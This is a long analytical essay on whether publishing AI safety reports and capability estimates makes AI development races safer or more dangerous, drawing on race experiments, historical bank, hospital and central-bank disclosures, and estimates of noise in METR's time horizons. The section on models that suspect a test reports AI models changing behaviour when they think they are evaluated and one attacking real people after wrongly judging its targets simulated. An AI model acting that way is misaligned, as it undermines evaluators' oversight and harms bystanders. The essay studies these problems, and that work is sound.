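In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 341 people played races between two developers. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance by 1, or develop unsafely and advance by 1.5. Unsafe rounds also earned more. From the fifth round on, each round had a one in five chance of being the last. The leader then won 100 points but could lose everything, with a probability equal to a stated maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the leader had developed unsafely.

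In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and compared them with the human players. They report that the human study's planned test found no clear difference in behaviour between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. In exploratory analyses, people were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind or when their rival had just chosen it.

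A model of how strategies spread in a population predicts a very different response, with unsafe choices falling from 98% to 2% as the risk rises from 60% to 90%. The human result is less surprising given the earlier calculation for this game, which showed that if both developers are safe or both are unsafe, neither has a reason to switch at either risk. Players therefore still have good reason to watch their rival after a warning raises the known risk this much.

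In both studies, every player knew the maximum risk, both sides' progress and the moves in the previous round. The experiments therefore can't show whether disclosing a rival's progress makes a race less safe. Researchers could test this by running the same race with progress hidden from some pairs and visible to others.

The nearest thing to a disclosure was a card that Pham and colleagues gave to one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, showing how each choice would immediately affect its payoff, progress and risk. The model could have worked this out from the rules. It made unsafe choices 61% of the time with the card and 52% without it. Each figure comes from only 30 races, and their uncertainty ranges overlap.

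### Do students stand in for boards, regulators and AI agents?

People in these experiments overreact to public signals, but by less than the equilibrium predicts. That tendency is more likely to carry over to other settings than any particular weight people put on the signal. Experience alone doesn't seem to remove it. Cornand and Heinemann saw no learning in up to 30 rounds of the beauty contest, except at r = 1.

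A company's board has much more at stake than students who earn about 20 euros, and it can pay advisers to predict how rivals will react, so it may reason further ahead. But even a board that reasons perfectly should respond to what other companies will actually do. In the running example, if all the others stop at two steps of reasoning, the board's best reply is to give the card a weight of 0.41, below the equilibrium weight of 0.56.

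Unlike the students, boards aren't told how precise a system card is or the value of r, and they can't replay a decision to see how it might have gone. A regulator with no rivals to match may be more like the students at r = 0, who used both signals correctly.

AI agents vary too much for students or any single model to represent them all. In the first five rounds of the two-player races, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%. People also varied more among themselves. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven patterns of play, and people showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

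Small changes in the instructions could also reverse an agent's response to its rivals. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was more often unsafe when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it was more often unsafe when leading (63%) than when last (50%). A model may also not understand the game it is playing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 17% of those that required calculating an expected payoff. A developer that relies on AI agents to interpret disclosures would need to test its chosen model with the instructions it plans to use.

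## What happened when banks, hospitals and central banks published

In experiments, people play for small sums under rules explained to them. Banks, hospitals and central banks have published findings that readers used to make decisions about their own savings or health, and researchers have measured the results using data on deposits, deaths and forecast errors.

### The 1932 list of borrowing banks

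In February 1932 the US government opened the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) to lend to banks struggling in the Great Depression. The public knew about the RFC but not which banks were borrowing from it. In July Congress began requiring monthly reports of new borrowers, which its clerks were supposed to keep confidential. The *New York Times* published the first list on 22 August. Anbil and Vossmeyer (2017), in *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*, write that the clerk of the House of Representatives released it on his own initiative, although the Senate majority leader had assured President Hoover that no list would be released without Congress's approval. But the historian Butkiewicz writes that the Speaker of the House ordered the release.

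The leak allows an unusually clean comparison between listed and unlisted banks, because the first list covered only loans authorised between 21 and 31 July. A bank whose loan was authorised on 20 July stayed off it, however weak the bank was. Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, found that depositors withdrew more from banks on the lists than from banks left off them. An early draft of that study put the loss at 5–7% in the ratio of deposits to assets, according to Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*. A later draft, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), reported that the effect faded for the first banks named once later lists named others. The published abstract no longer mentions this. If this is right, being named did less damage to a bank when depositors could see how many others had borrowed too.

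The later lists are weaker evidence because banks that borrowed after August knew their names might come out. Those that borrowed anyway were probably the most desperate.

Listed banks also lent less. In the Federal Reserve's Atlanta district, Anbil and Vossmeyer compared them with banks that borrowed only from the Fed's own emergency facility, the discount window, where borrowing stayed confidential. The listed banks' loan portfolios fell by 15.3 percentage points relative to that group. For banks that kept using the RFC after the leak, the relative fall was 5.5 points.

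The leak may have done more harm by discouraging banks from asking for help. In five states that Vossmeyer studied, applications from banks new to the RFC fell from 3.45 a day to 0.60. The RFC rejected about the same share as before, so fear of refusal doesn't explain the drop. But these figures exaggerate the effect of publication, because every applicant was new when the RFC opened and the supply of banks that had never applied shrank with time. Including repeat applications and renewals, the total fell only from 4.71 a day to 4.03. After allowing for the previous day's applications, Vossmeyer still estimates that disclosure raised the chance of a day with no new applicants by 23 percentage points. Vossmeyer notes, however, that an earlier study by Mason, using data on Federal Reserve member banks, found positive effects from publication.

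The banks that avoided the RFC after the leak were the stronger ones. Anbil and Vossmeyer, in *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, followed 88 banks that used only the discount window after the leak and 44 that went to the RFC. The two groups had similar balance sheets in 1931, but by the end of 1933 the RFC group held fewer Treasury securities, a difference of about 12% of deposits. Borrowing from the RFC had become a sign of weakness partly because banks avoided it if they could. Anbil and Vossmeyer point out that this sign could help supervisors decide which banks to watch.

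In *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024) found that banks, especially smaller ones, were still reluctant to borrow from the discount window between 2014 and 2024.

### A public signal with the government behind it

In March 1933, after a nationwide panic, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country and let the sound ones reopen in stages. Regulators had only days to decide. They relied on recent examinations, but they also wanted every community to have a bank, and politics played some part. The reopening date was therefore a noisy public signal of a bank's health. Roosevelt tried to stop people from judging banks by it, saying on the radio that a bank opening later was "in exactly the same status as the bank that opens tomorrow".

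Depositors still treated the reopening date as a sign of a bank's strength. *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023) traced 16,790 banks, of which 11,793 had fully reopened by the end of March. Deposits grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at comparable or stronger banks that reopened days or weeks later, and the difference lasted for a decade. The reopening date predicted deposit growth much better than a bank's reserves and capital did, even though anyone could look those up in a commercial directory.

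This looks like the overreaction in Morris and Shin's model, though it isn't proof. The date also reflected some information that examiners had and depositors didn't, so it deserved some weight, but nobody can say exactly how much.

The episode went well for the country as a whole. In the first half of March, people returned more gold to the banks than they had withdrawn since the start of the year. Money had moved from late-opening banks to early ones, but Jaremski and colleagues found no measurable effect on how fast different places recovered from the Depression. Unlike in 1932, the government had promised that only sound banks would open and that it would support them.

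### What investors learned from stress tests

In a stress test, a supervisor calculates whether each bank would have enough capital left after an imagined recession. In the 2013 American test, for example, unemployment rose to 12% and share prices fell by more than half. Ordinary bank examinations are confidential, but the Federal Reserve has published stress test results for individual banks since 2009, when it tested the 19 largest during the financial crisis. It released each bank's projected losses by type of asset and any capital shortfall (Dogra and Rhee, 2017). Ten banks together needed about $75 billion more capital, and the Treasury had promised to supply whatever they couldn't raise from investors.

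Morgan, Peristiani and Savino studied share prices around the 2009 stress test announcement in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*. Investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much, and banks with larger shortfalls than expected lost value. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner later found that American stress test results moved share prices by more than usual, in both directions, and especially at riskier banks. Both studies show that investors learned something, but they can't show that the economy was better off as a result, since prices also move on harmful information.

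Published tests have also given false comfort. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed the European test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October.

Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, conclude that publishing the results makes the banking system more stable but can make individual banks behave worse. Three of their four reasons for caution are that investors may put too much weight on the public result and run, that investors may stop gathering their own information, and that managers may take short-sighted actions to pass. The first two also appear in the models. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, Goldstein and Sapra advise the Fed to limit such actions by keeping its test models secret, so that banks can't "study to the test", and by publishing detailed exposures, so that investors can spot cheating.

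Their remaining reason is that information can destroy insurance, an argument the economist Jack Hirshleifer made in 1971. Suppose ten farmers agree to compensate whichever of them loses a crop to hail. If, before they sign, a perfect forecast reveals whose farm the hail will hit, the other nine have no reason to take part. The forecast saves no crops, and it removes protection that all ten wanted. This harm doesn't require noise in the forecast or overreaction to it, and it gets worse as the forecast becomes more accurate.

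Goldstein and Leitner modeled this effect in bank stress tests in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018). In an example with invented numbers, ten banks each need 100 in cash and can raise it only by selling assets that investors can't tell apart. Five banks have assets worth 130 and five have assets worth 80. The average is 105, so if the regulator publishes nothing, every bank can sell for 105 and survive. If it publishes every bank's value, the five weak banks can raise only 80 each and fail.

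If a crisis cuts the values to 110 and 70, the average falls to 90, so without disclosure no bank can raise 100 and all ten fail. Publishing every value saves the five strong banks. A vaguer announcement can save six, if the regulator gives the same pass mark to the five strong banks and one weak one, because their average value is about 103. In normal times, the strong banks raise the average enough for every bank to get funding without disclosure. Some disclosure becomes necessary when they no longer can.

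The vaguer announcement works only if investors trust a regulator that they know is passing a weak bank. In 2020, the Fed planned to withhold individual banks' results from a pandemic stress test. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti argued in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that anything short of full transparency would damage the tests' credibility and risk instability. A regulator with a good reputation can be vaguer, but it can lose that reputation by doing so.

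### Report cards for heart surgery

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of risk that are not in any database, so refusing a dangerous case could lower a surgeon's published rate. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they had begun accepting only healthier candidates because of the published rates.

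In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared changes in these two states with changes elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. They mainly studied elderly people admitted with a heart attack, about 1.8 million patients. Hospitals can't easily turn away people having heart attacks, so this group includes patients whom surgeons refused to operate on.

The study measured how ill patients had been by their hospital use in the previous year. On this measure, average illness among bypass patients in the two states fell by 4–5% relative to elsewhere, but it did not fall among heart attack patients. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and all the extra operations went to healthier patients. Sicker patients also received fewer angioplasties, the main alternative to a bypass.

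| Heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania | Estimated effect of report cards |
|---|---|
| Hospital spending in the following year, all patients | Up about 4% |
| Return to hospital with heart failure, healthier patients | Down about 0.2 points |
| Return to hospital with heart failure, sicker patients | Up about 2 points, from a base of 9.4% |
| Death within a year, sicker patients | Up 0.8 points under one assumed start date, no clear change under the other |

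Earlier studies had found that the report cards saved lives. Dranove and colleagues got the same result when they looked only at people who had the operation, whose death rate fell by about one percentage point. They attribute this fall to surgeons operating on healthier people. The published number improved even though sicker heart patients as a group, whether or not they had surgery, did worse.

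The report cards did some good in these years. Severely ill heart attack patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a stand-in for high quality. The study covers at most the first four years, and because only two states published, anything else that changed there could look like an effect of publication. When those states were compared with three neighbouring states, the harm to sicker patients was statistically significant but the rise in spending was not. Dranove and colleagues do not conclude that report cards are harmful in general. They suggest grading hospitals on everyone who arrives with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, which would make it harder to select patients.

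Later studies found gains in quality. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004) found that New York hospitals with poor ratings lost some of their healthier patients to competitors, and that these hospitals' adjusted death rates then fell. Part of that fall may be luck, because a hospital that has had an unusually bad year tends to look better the next. Kolstad (2013) found that surgeons in Pennsylvania improved about four times as much in response to learning how they compared with their peers as in response to the prospect of losing patients.

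If report cards improve care mainly by appealing to surgeons' professional pride, a confidential comparison might achieve much of the benefit while giving them less reason to avoid risky patients. The evidence on this conflicts. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) interprets the research, including a 2012 study by Chen and Meinecke, as showing that report cards improve quality only when the public can see them. Patient selection also appeared only when the report cards were public.

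### Do forecasters follow central banks into error?

Morris and Shin's theory began with central banks, but the field evidence there is less dramatic. Fujiwara (2005) found that the Bank of Japan's forecasts influenced those of professional forecasters, but not the other way around. Ehrmann, Eijffinger and Fratzscher (2012) found that private forecasters in 12 advanced economies disagreed less when central banks disclosed more, including their own forecasts.

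Less disagreement can mean that forecasters know more, that they share more of their mistakes, or both. If forecasters care only about being right and have private signals of precision 4, as in the running example, raising the precision of the public forecast from 1 to 4 reduces a typical forecaster's error from 4.5 points to 3.5. But it raises the error in the average of a large group from 2.0 points to 2.5, because everyone gives more weight to the same public forecast. Whether publication appears to have helped therefore depends on whether a study measures individual forecasts or only the consensus.

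Direct evidence on whether central bank openness makes forecasts more accurate is mixed. Swanson (2006) found that as the Federal Reserve became more open from the late 1980s, American forecasters disagreed less about interest rates and were less surprised by the Fed's decisions. Interest rates are the easiest case, since the Fed sets short-term rates itself and was partly announcing its own plans. A safety framework in which a developer says when it will pause is similar. A system card is more like a forecast of inflation, which the central bank influences but can't set. Lustenberger and Rossi (2020), using forecasts from 73 countries, found no consistent benefit from transparency, and larger forecast errors where central banks communicated more often. But central banks may communicate more when the economy is hard to predict, which would produce the same pattern.

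None of these studies measures how much research forecasters stopped doing, so support for the crowding out that the models predict still comes mostly from theory and laboratory evidence.

### What separated the good cases from the bad

| What became public | Backing for those who looked weak | Way to look better without being better | Could readers run? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC borrowers, 1932 | None beyond the loan | Not asking for help | Yes | Withdrawals; stronger banks stayed away |
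| Bank reopening dates, 1933 | Government support for reopened banks | Little | Yes | Deposits returned, but less to late openers |
| US stress test, 2009 | Treasury capital | Little, the first time | Yes | Investors learned the size of the gaps |
| Bypass death rates, 1990s | None | Refusing risky patients | No | Sicker patients did worse at first; later gains in quality |
| Central bank forecasts | Not needed | Little | No | More agreement, mixed accuracy |

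The five cases differ in too many ways to prove which condition mattered most, but the evidence is strongest for government backing. Depositors could withdraw their money in both 1932 and 1933, and the main change was the government's promise to back the banks. *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2017) reports similar evidence from daily account balances at an American bank that failed after the 2008 crisis. Uninsured depositors withdrew money after bad news from regulators, and government guarantees reduced the outflow.

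AI developers have no such backing. A developer that publishes an alarming result may have to fix the problem at its own expense while competitors take its customers. The law can stop it from staying silent, as banks did by avoiding the RFC, but can't easily make it search hard for bad results.

AI disclosures most resemble the surgeons' report cards in how easy they are to game. A developer usually chooses its own tests and how hard to push the model during them, and it decides which models to release. Because California does not publish assessments of internal use, a developer can improve its public record without becoming any safer by keeping its most dangerous model in-house, much as a surgeon's record improved when the sickest patients went without surgery.

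Runs are less of a threat to AI developers than to banks because a customer who leaves an AI supplier after others have left, unlike a depositor, usually loses little by being late. A developer that must raise new money every year is more exposed, since each investor may hold back for fear that the others will. Hirshleifer's argument is also weaker here because AI developers don't pool their risks as banks do, though it could apply to liability insurance.

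The analogy is weakest on who gets hurt and what competitors learn. Depositors and patients were reading about risks to themselves, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who are not its customers. A bank that saw a rival's name on the RFC's list learned nothing that would help it build something more dangerous. Researchers could also check a hospital's rating against later deaths, or a forecast against later inflation. AI catastrophes are too rare to allow this kind of check, so researchers have to estimate the precision of a safety report in other ways.

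## How noisy AI safety reports are, and how closely developers follow one another

The simplest way to estimate the noise in a safety report is to start with the evaluator's published margin of error. METR publishes one for its time horizons, which express an AI model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then has the model attempt each task several times. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

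METR's time-horizon chart is one of the most influential public signals about AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it helped prompt calls for a slowdown and presumably convinced many investors that AI would pay off.

### From a published interval to a precision

In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Errors in a time horizon are multiplicative, so doublings are the natural unit, and this interval spans 3.64 of them. If errors in doublings are normally distributed, a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations. The standard deviation is then 0.93 doublings, which means the estimate is typically off by a factor of almost two, and the precision, α, is 1/0.93², or about 1.16.

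This treats the interval as symmetrical, but the upper end is 2.5 doublings above the estimate and the lower end only 1.2 below it. The upper half alone implies a precision of 0.6, and the lower half alone implies 2.8. METR could therefore be fairly sure that Opus 4.6 wasn't much weaker than estimated, but much less sure that it wasn't far stronger, and that possibility matters more for safety.

Estimates for weaker models are more precise. In an analysis from March, METR (2026) put the usual interval at about a factor of two in each direction, which gives a precision of 3.8. But public estimates have become less precise as the models have become more worrying. METR's suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so it has too few tasks that the strongest models fail. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of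 its hardest software tasks in June, it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

### Errors that more testing doesn't remove

A confidence interval covers random error, which would change if METR drew another set of tasks, but not bias, which pushes every result in the same direction. The models in the earlier sections also leave out bias.

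In March 2026, METR found that a mistake in its curve-fitting had inflated recent models' time horizons. Correcting it lowered them by up to 20%. Several of METR's other choices are open to question. For example, METR uses an expert's figure for the 29% of tasks where human completion times are missing or unusable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the uncertainty in human times matters.

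| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% time horizons | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Down by up to 35% | METR |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | Down by about 30%, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible | METR |
| Leave out tasks that anyone can read | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, little change for most others | METR |
| Count people's failed attempts | Up by 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
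| Assume human times are all too long or all too short | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | ErnestScribbler |

Some corrections raise the estimates and others lower them, so readers can't simply subtract the bias. The growth rate is more reliable. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10%, because a bias that inflates every model's horizon equally doesn't affect the trend. Most disclosures report on a single model, though, and the same bias would distort their results.

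Suppose the factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, is the standard deviation of a bias whose direction nobody knows. Adding its variance to that of the random error lowers a report's precision, α, from 1.16 to 0.43. Ten reports would have a combined precision of 11.6 if their errors were purely random, but only 0.65 if they all shared the bias.

A benchmark can also measure its own tasks accurately but mislead readers about other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations on METR's scale with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, a gap of about five doublings and far outside any published interval. This is one commentator's calculation, and it compares tidy test problems with messy office work. Although it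 doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, it shows how wrong readers could be if they took METR's chart as a measure of what AI can do in a real laboratory.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, because models had seen some of its problems in training and many of the answer checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing the problems in training raises a model's score, while the faulty checks lower it. Both faults affected every SWE-bench Verified score that developers had published in their system cards.

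### Models that suspect a test

Another problem with behavioural tests is that a model may act differently when it thinks it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently. Anthropic's own audit of the released model looked for cases where the suspicion shaped a real choice and found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card contains little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the change in behaviour. Without an estimate of this bias, readers have reason to trust the audit less but don't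 know which way to adjust its results.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse, not only better, so audits don't always understate the danger. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An evaluator who dismisses bad behaviour because the model believed it was in a simulation could miss a real danger, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise counting such behaviour as important evidence.

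### What developers choose to publish

Accurate results can still mislead if only some of them are published. Suppose a developer runs two tests of a model, each with the random error METR had for Opus 4.6, and publishes only the lower result. On average, that result will understate the model's time horizon by about 30%, or by almost half if the developer runs four tests and publishes the lowest. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, describe subtler methods with precedents in the tobacco, drug and chemical industries. A company can steer which research gets done, limit who sees it, influence how much people trust it, or avoid acknowledging a risk.

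Published results can be selective even when no one acts in bad faith. METR has too few staff to test every model and warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record. Public data also leave out models that developers use only internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one can argue that progress has kept its old pace apart from a single jump, but that this argument becomes untenable once Anthropic's internal models are included.

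Those internal data came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable motive, and METR disclosed which conclusions depended on redacted material, but outsiders can't judge for themselves how precise those conclusions are.

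### Who already knows what

The METR assessment also changed its readers' views by different amounts. Its central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a "strong update" towards AI soon automating its own research. Mowshowitz, who had taken the companies' earlier hints seriously, barely changed his position. Anthropic's staff presumably learned the least, because most of the evidence came from them.

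In the model, these readers differ in β, the precision of their private signals. Nobody has published a measurement of β, so the values here are guesses. A developer with a model of the same generation has run hundreds of tests on it and watched its staff use it for months, so its private estimate of what that generation can do might typically be off by a factor of 1.4, which gives β = 4. A developer well behind the leaders has to infer everything from demonstrations and rumours, and might be off by a factor of 4, which gives β = 0.25.

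Suppose the leading developer and the laggard both privately estimate a new model's horizon at 6 hours, then read METR's estimate of 12 hours. If they care only about being right and trust the published interval, the leader raises its estimate to 7 hours and the laggard raises its estimate to 10.6.

METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain too. A β far above 4 is hard to believe except for a developer's view of its own model.

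Private signals are also less independent than the number of tests suggests. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR had ten working days of access to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. The assessment of Mythos 5.2 was similar, although METR (2026) directs readers to its later assessment, which used much more internal information.

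This weakens the evaluation as a check. If a developer's tests and an evaluator's each have precision 4 and independent errors, their average has precision 8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because both rest on the same benchmark scores, the average has precision 4.4, so the evaluator's tests add only about a tenth of the precision that independent tests would. A correlated check can still catch mistakes in reasoning or an unjustified conclusion, which is much of what METR does, but it is poor at catching a faulty benchmark.

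### How closely developers follow one another

No developer has published a figure for its coordination motive, r. The closest evidence is in safety frameworks, some of which make a company's precautions depend on what its rivals do.

In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes its commitment to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". While Anthropic is clearly ahead, it can follow its own judgment of the danger, and r may be close to 0. If it comes to believe that a rival has caught up, the commitment lapses. A rival's system card could change that belief even if it contained no new information about how dangerous AI is.

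The other two leading companies based their conditions on other developers' safeguards rather than on leads. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Both companies may have changed these clauses since, but as written the clauses come close to stating that r is above 0.

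By contrast, an older promise in OpenAI's Charter, which Felstead (2025) discusses in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, should make OpenAI slow down when it learns that a safety-conscious rival is ahead. If such a project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project", though this promise has not yet been tested.

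The calls for a joint slowdown are further evidence that developers watch one another. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed July's "Pacing the Frontier" statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The September letter went further by asking laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework.

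Neither document measures r. Signing a statement is easy, and the signatories disagreed about what it meant. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines saw the main value in a shared awareness that coordination was needed, which amounts to common knowledge.

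Companies don't always follow one another. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic held its position, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. This is hard to reconcile with an r close to 1.

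Among leading developers, r is perhaps between 0.3 and 0.8. Antitrust law may push it towards the upper end for published information. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter laboratories from working together on safety. If lawyers discourage developers from agreeing on safeguards in private, each developer will rely more on the others' public documents to guess their plans.

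### When would publication hurt?

By the earlier rule, a public report is worse than silence when r is above (1 + α/β)/2. The table applies this rule to METR's interval for Opus 4.6. The last column assumes that readers ignore the interval's possible bias and act as if α were 1.16, although allowing for that bias reduces α to 0.43.

| Typical private error | β | Readers it might describe | Harmful r: random error only | Harmful r: readers allow for bias | Harmful r: readers overlook bias |
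|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 4 | 0.25 | Investors; developers well behind | None | None | None |
| Factor of 2 | 1 | Regulators; software defenders | None | Above 0.72 | Above 0.24 |
| Factor of 1.4 | 4 | Leading developers | Above 0.65 | Above 0.55 | Any |
| Factor of 1.2 | 16 | A developer judging its own model | Above 0.54 | Above 0.51 | Any |

For leading developers, the thresholds of 0.55 and 0.65 fall in the middle of the guessed range for r, so the model can't settle whether the report would help or hurt them. For a developer well behind, the report improves its choice of safeguards whatever r is. (It may also help that developer to catch up, which is a separate harm.)

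The last column is the most troubling because it shows that a report can do harm even when r is below one half, if readers overlook bias. A leading developer that cares only about being right should give the report a weight of 0.10, but it gives 0.22 if it trusts the published interval. Publishing then does harm because that is more than twice the correct weight. Printing an honest estimate of the possible bias beside the interval would do more to make publication safe than modestly increasing the number of tasks.

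Harm is less likely than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, people in experiments usually gave public signals less than their equilibrium weight, so real thresholds are probably somewhat higher when readers allow for bias. Second, the table assumes the public would know nothing without the report. By Svensson's result, one more report with an independent error can't do harm if existing public information is at least an eighth as precise as private signals. For leading developers, that minimum is a precision of 0.5, which means public knowledge that is typically off by a factor of 2.7.

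METR's trend probably provides that much precision. In January 2026 Cotra publicly forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be between 15 and 40 hours, with about a one in five chance that it would be shorter and the same chance that it would be longer. At face value, this implies a precision of 1.4. By March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative, so its real precision was lower. A new result from the same tasks would also share many of the earlier results' errors. Still, publishing another time horizon is unlikely to do much harm. The table applies better to the first report on a danger that nobody has publicly measured.

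Only the random part of α comes from data. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests how large the bias might be but doesn't establish its actual size, and β and r are guesses. Time horizons measure ability, which is at best a rough guide to danger.

### Investors, regulators and defenders

Investors have strong reasons to match one another, since a share is worth what others will pay and a start-up needs several backers, so their r could be 0.9. Most have so little private information about models that a noisy report still improves each one's estimate. But if their private errors were independent, with r at 0.9 and β at 0.25, the report would make the average estimate of five or more investors less accurate than it would be with no report, because they would all share the report's error. One chart could then move a large amount of money into or out of data centres. Investors' private errors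 are surely not independent, however, which makes the loss of accuracy smaller.

A regulator is responsible for its own jurisdiction and has no customers to lose, so r may be no more than 0.3. The close resemblance between the California, New York and Illinois laws suggests that it isn't 0. At 0.3, the report does slight harm if regulators overlook the bias, which puts the threshold at 0.24, but clearly helps if they allow for it, which raises the threshold to 0.72. Few regulators have the staff to work out the bias themselves, so the evaluator would have to explain it to them.

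Defenders, such as the teams that maintain widely used software, know their own systems well but know little about the newest models. They often gain by dividing up the work, so their r is low or even negative, and in the table a report does them no harm even if they overlook its bias. But a time horizon is rarely the information they need. A report that wrongly names one kind of software as the most exposed could draw many teams to that software and leave the real weakness unattended, even if the teams care little about matching one another.

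## What happens to safety when rivals learn each other's capabilities

Most safety reports also reveal how capable a model is. A developer that explains why its new model needs stricter cyber safeguards has to say which attacks the model can carry out, and METR's time horizons let anyone rank one company's models against another's. In the race models below, even perfectly accurate information about rivals' capabilities can lead developers to take less care.

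### A race that the best performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability x between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is x − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

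A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When each of two teams knows only its own capability, x, it sets its safety at x/(1 + e), capped at 1. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by e, also capped at 1.

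Let e be 0.5 and μ be 2, and suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3. If capabilities are private, the stronger team chooses complete safety and wins with no risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public and the stronger team still chooses complete safety, the weaker team can win by setting its own safety just under 0.8. It would do so, because winning that way is worth almost 0.8 to it and letting the leader win is worth only 0.5. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.4. To win, the weaker team would now have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). Publication raises the risk of disaster from zero to 60%.

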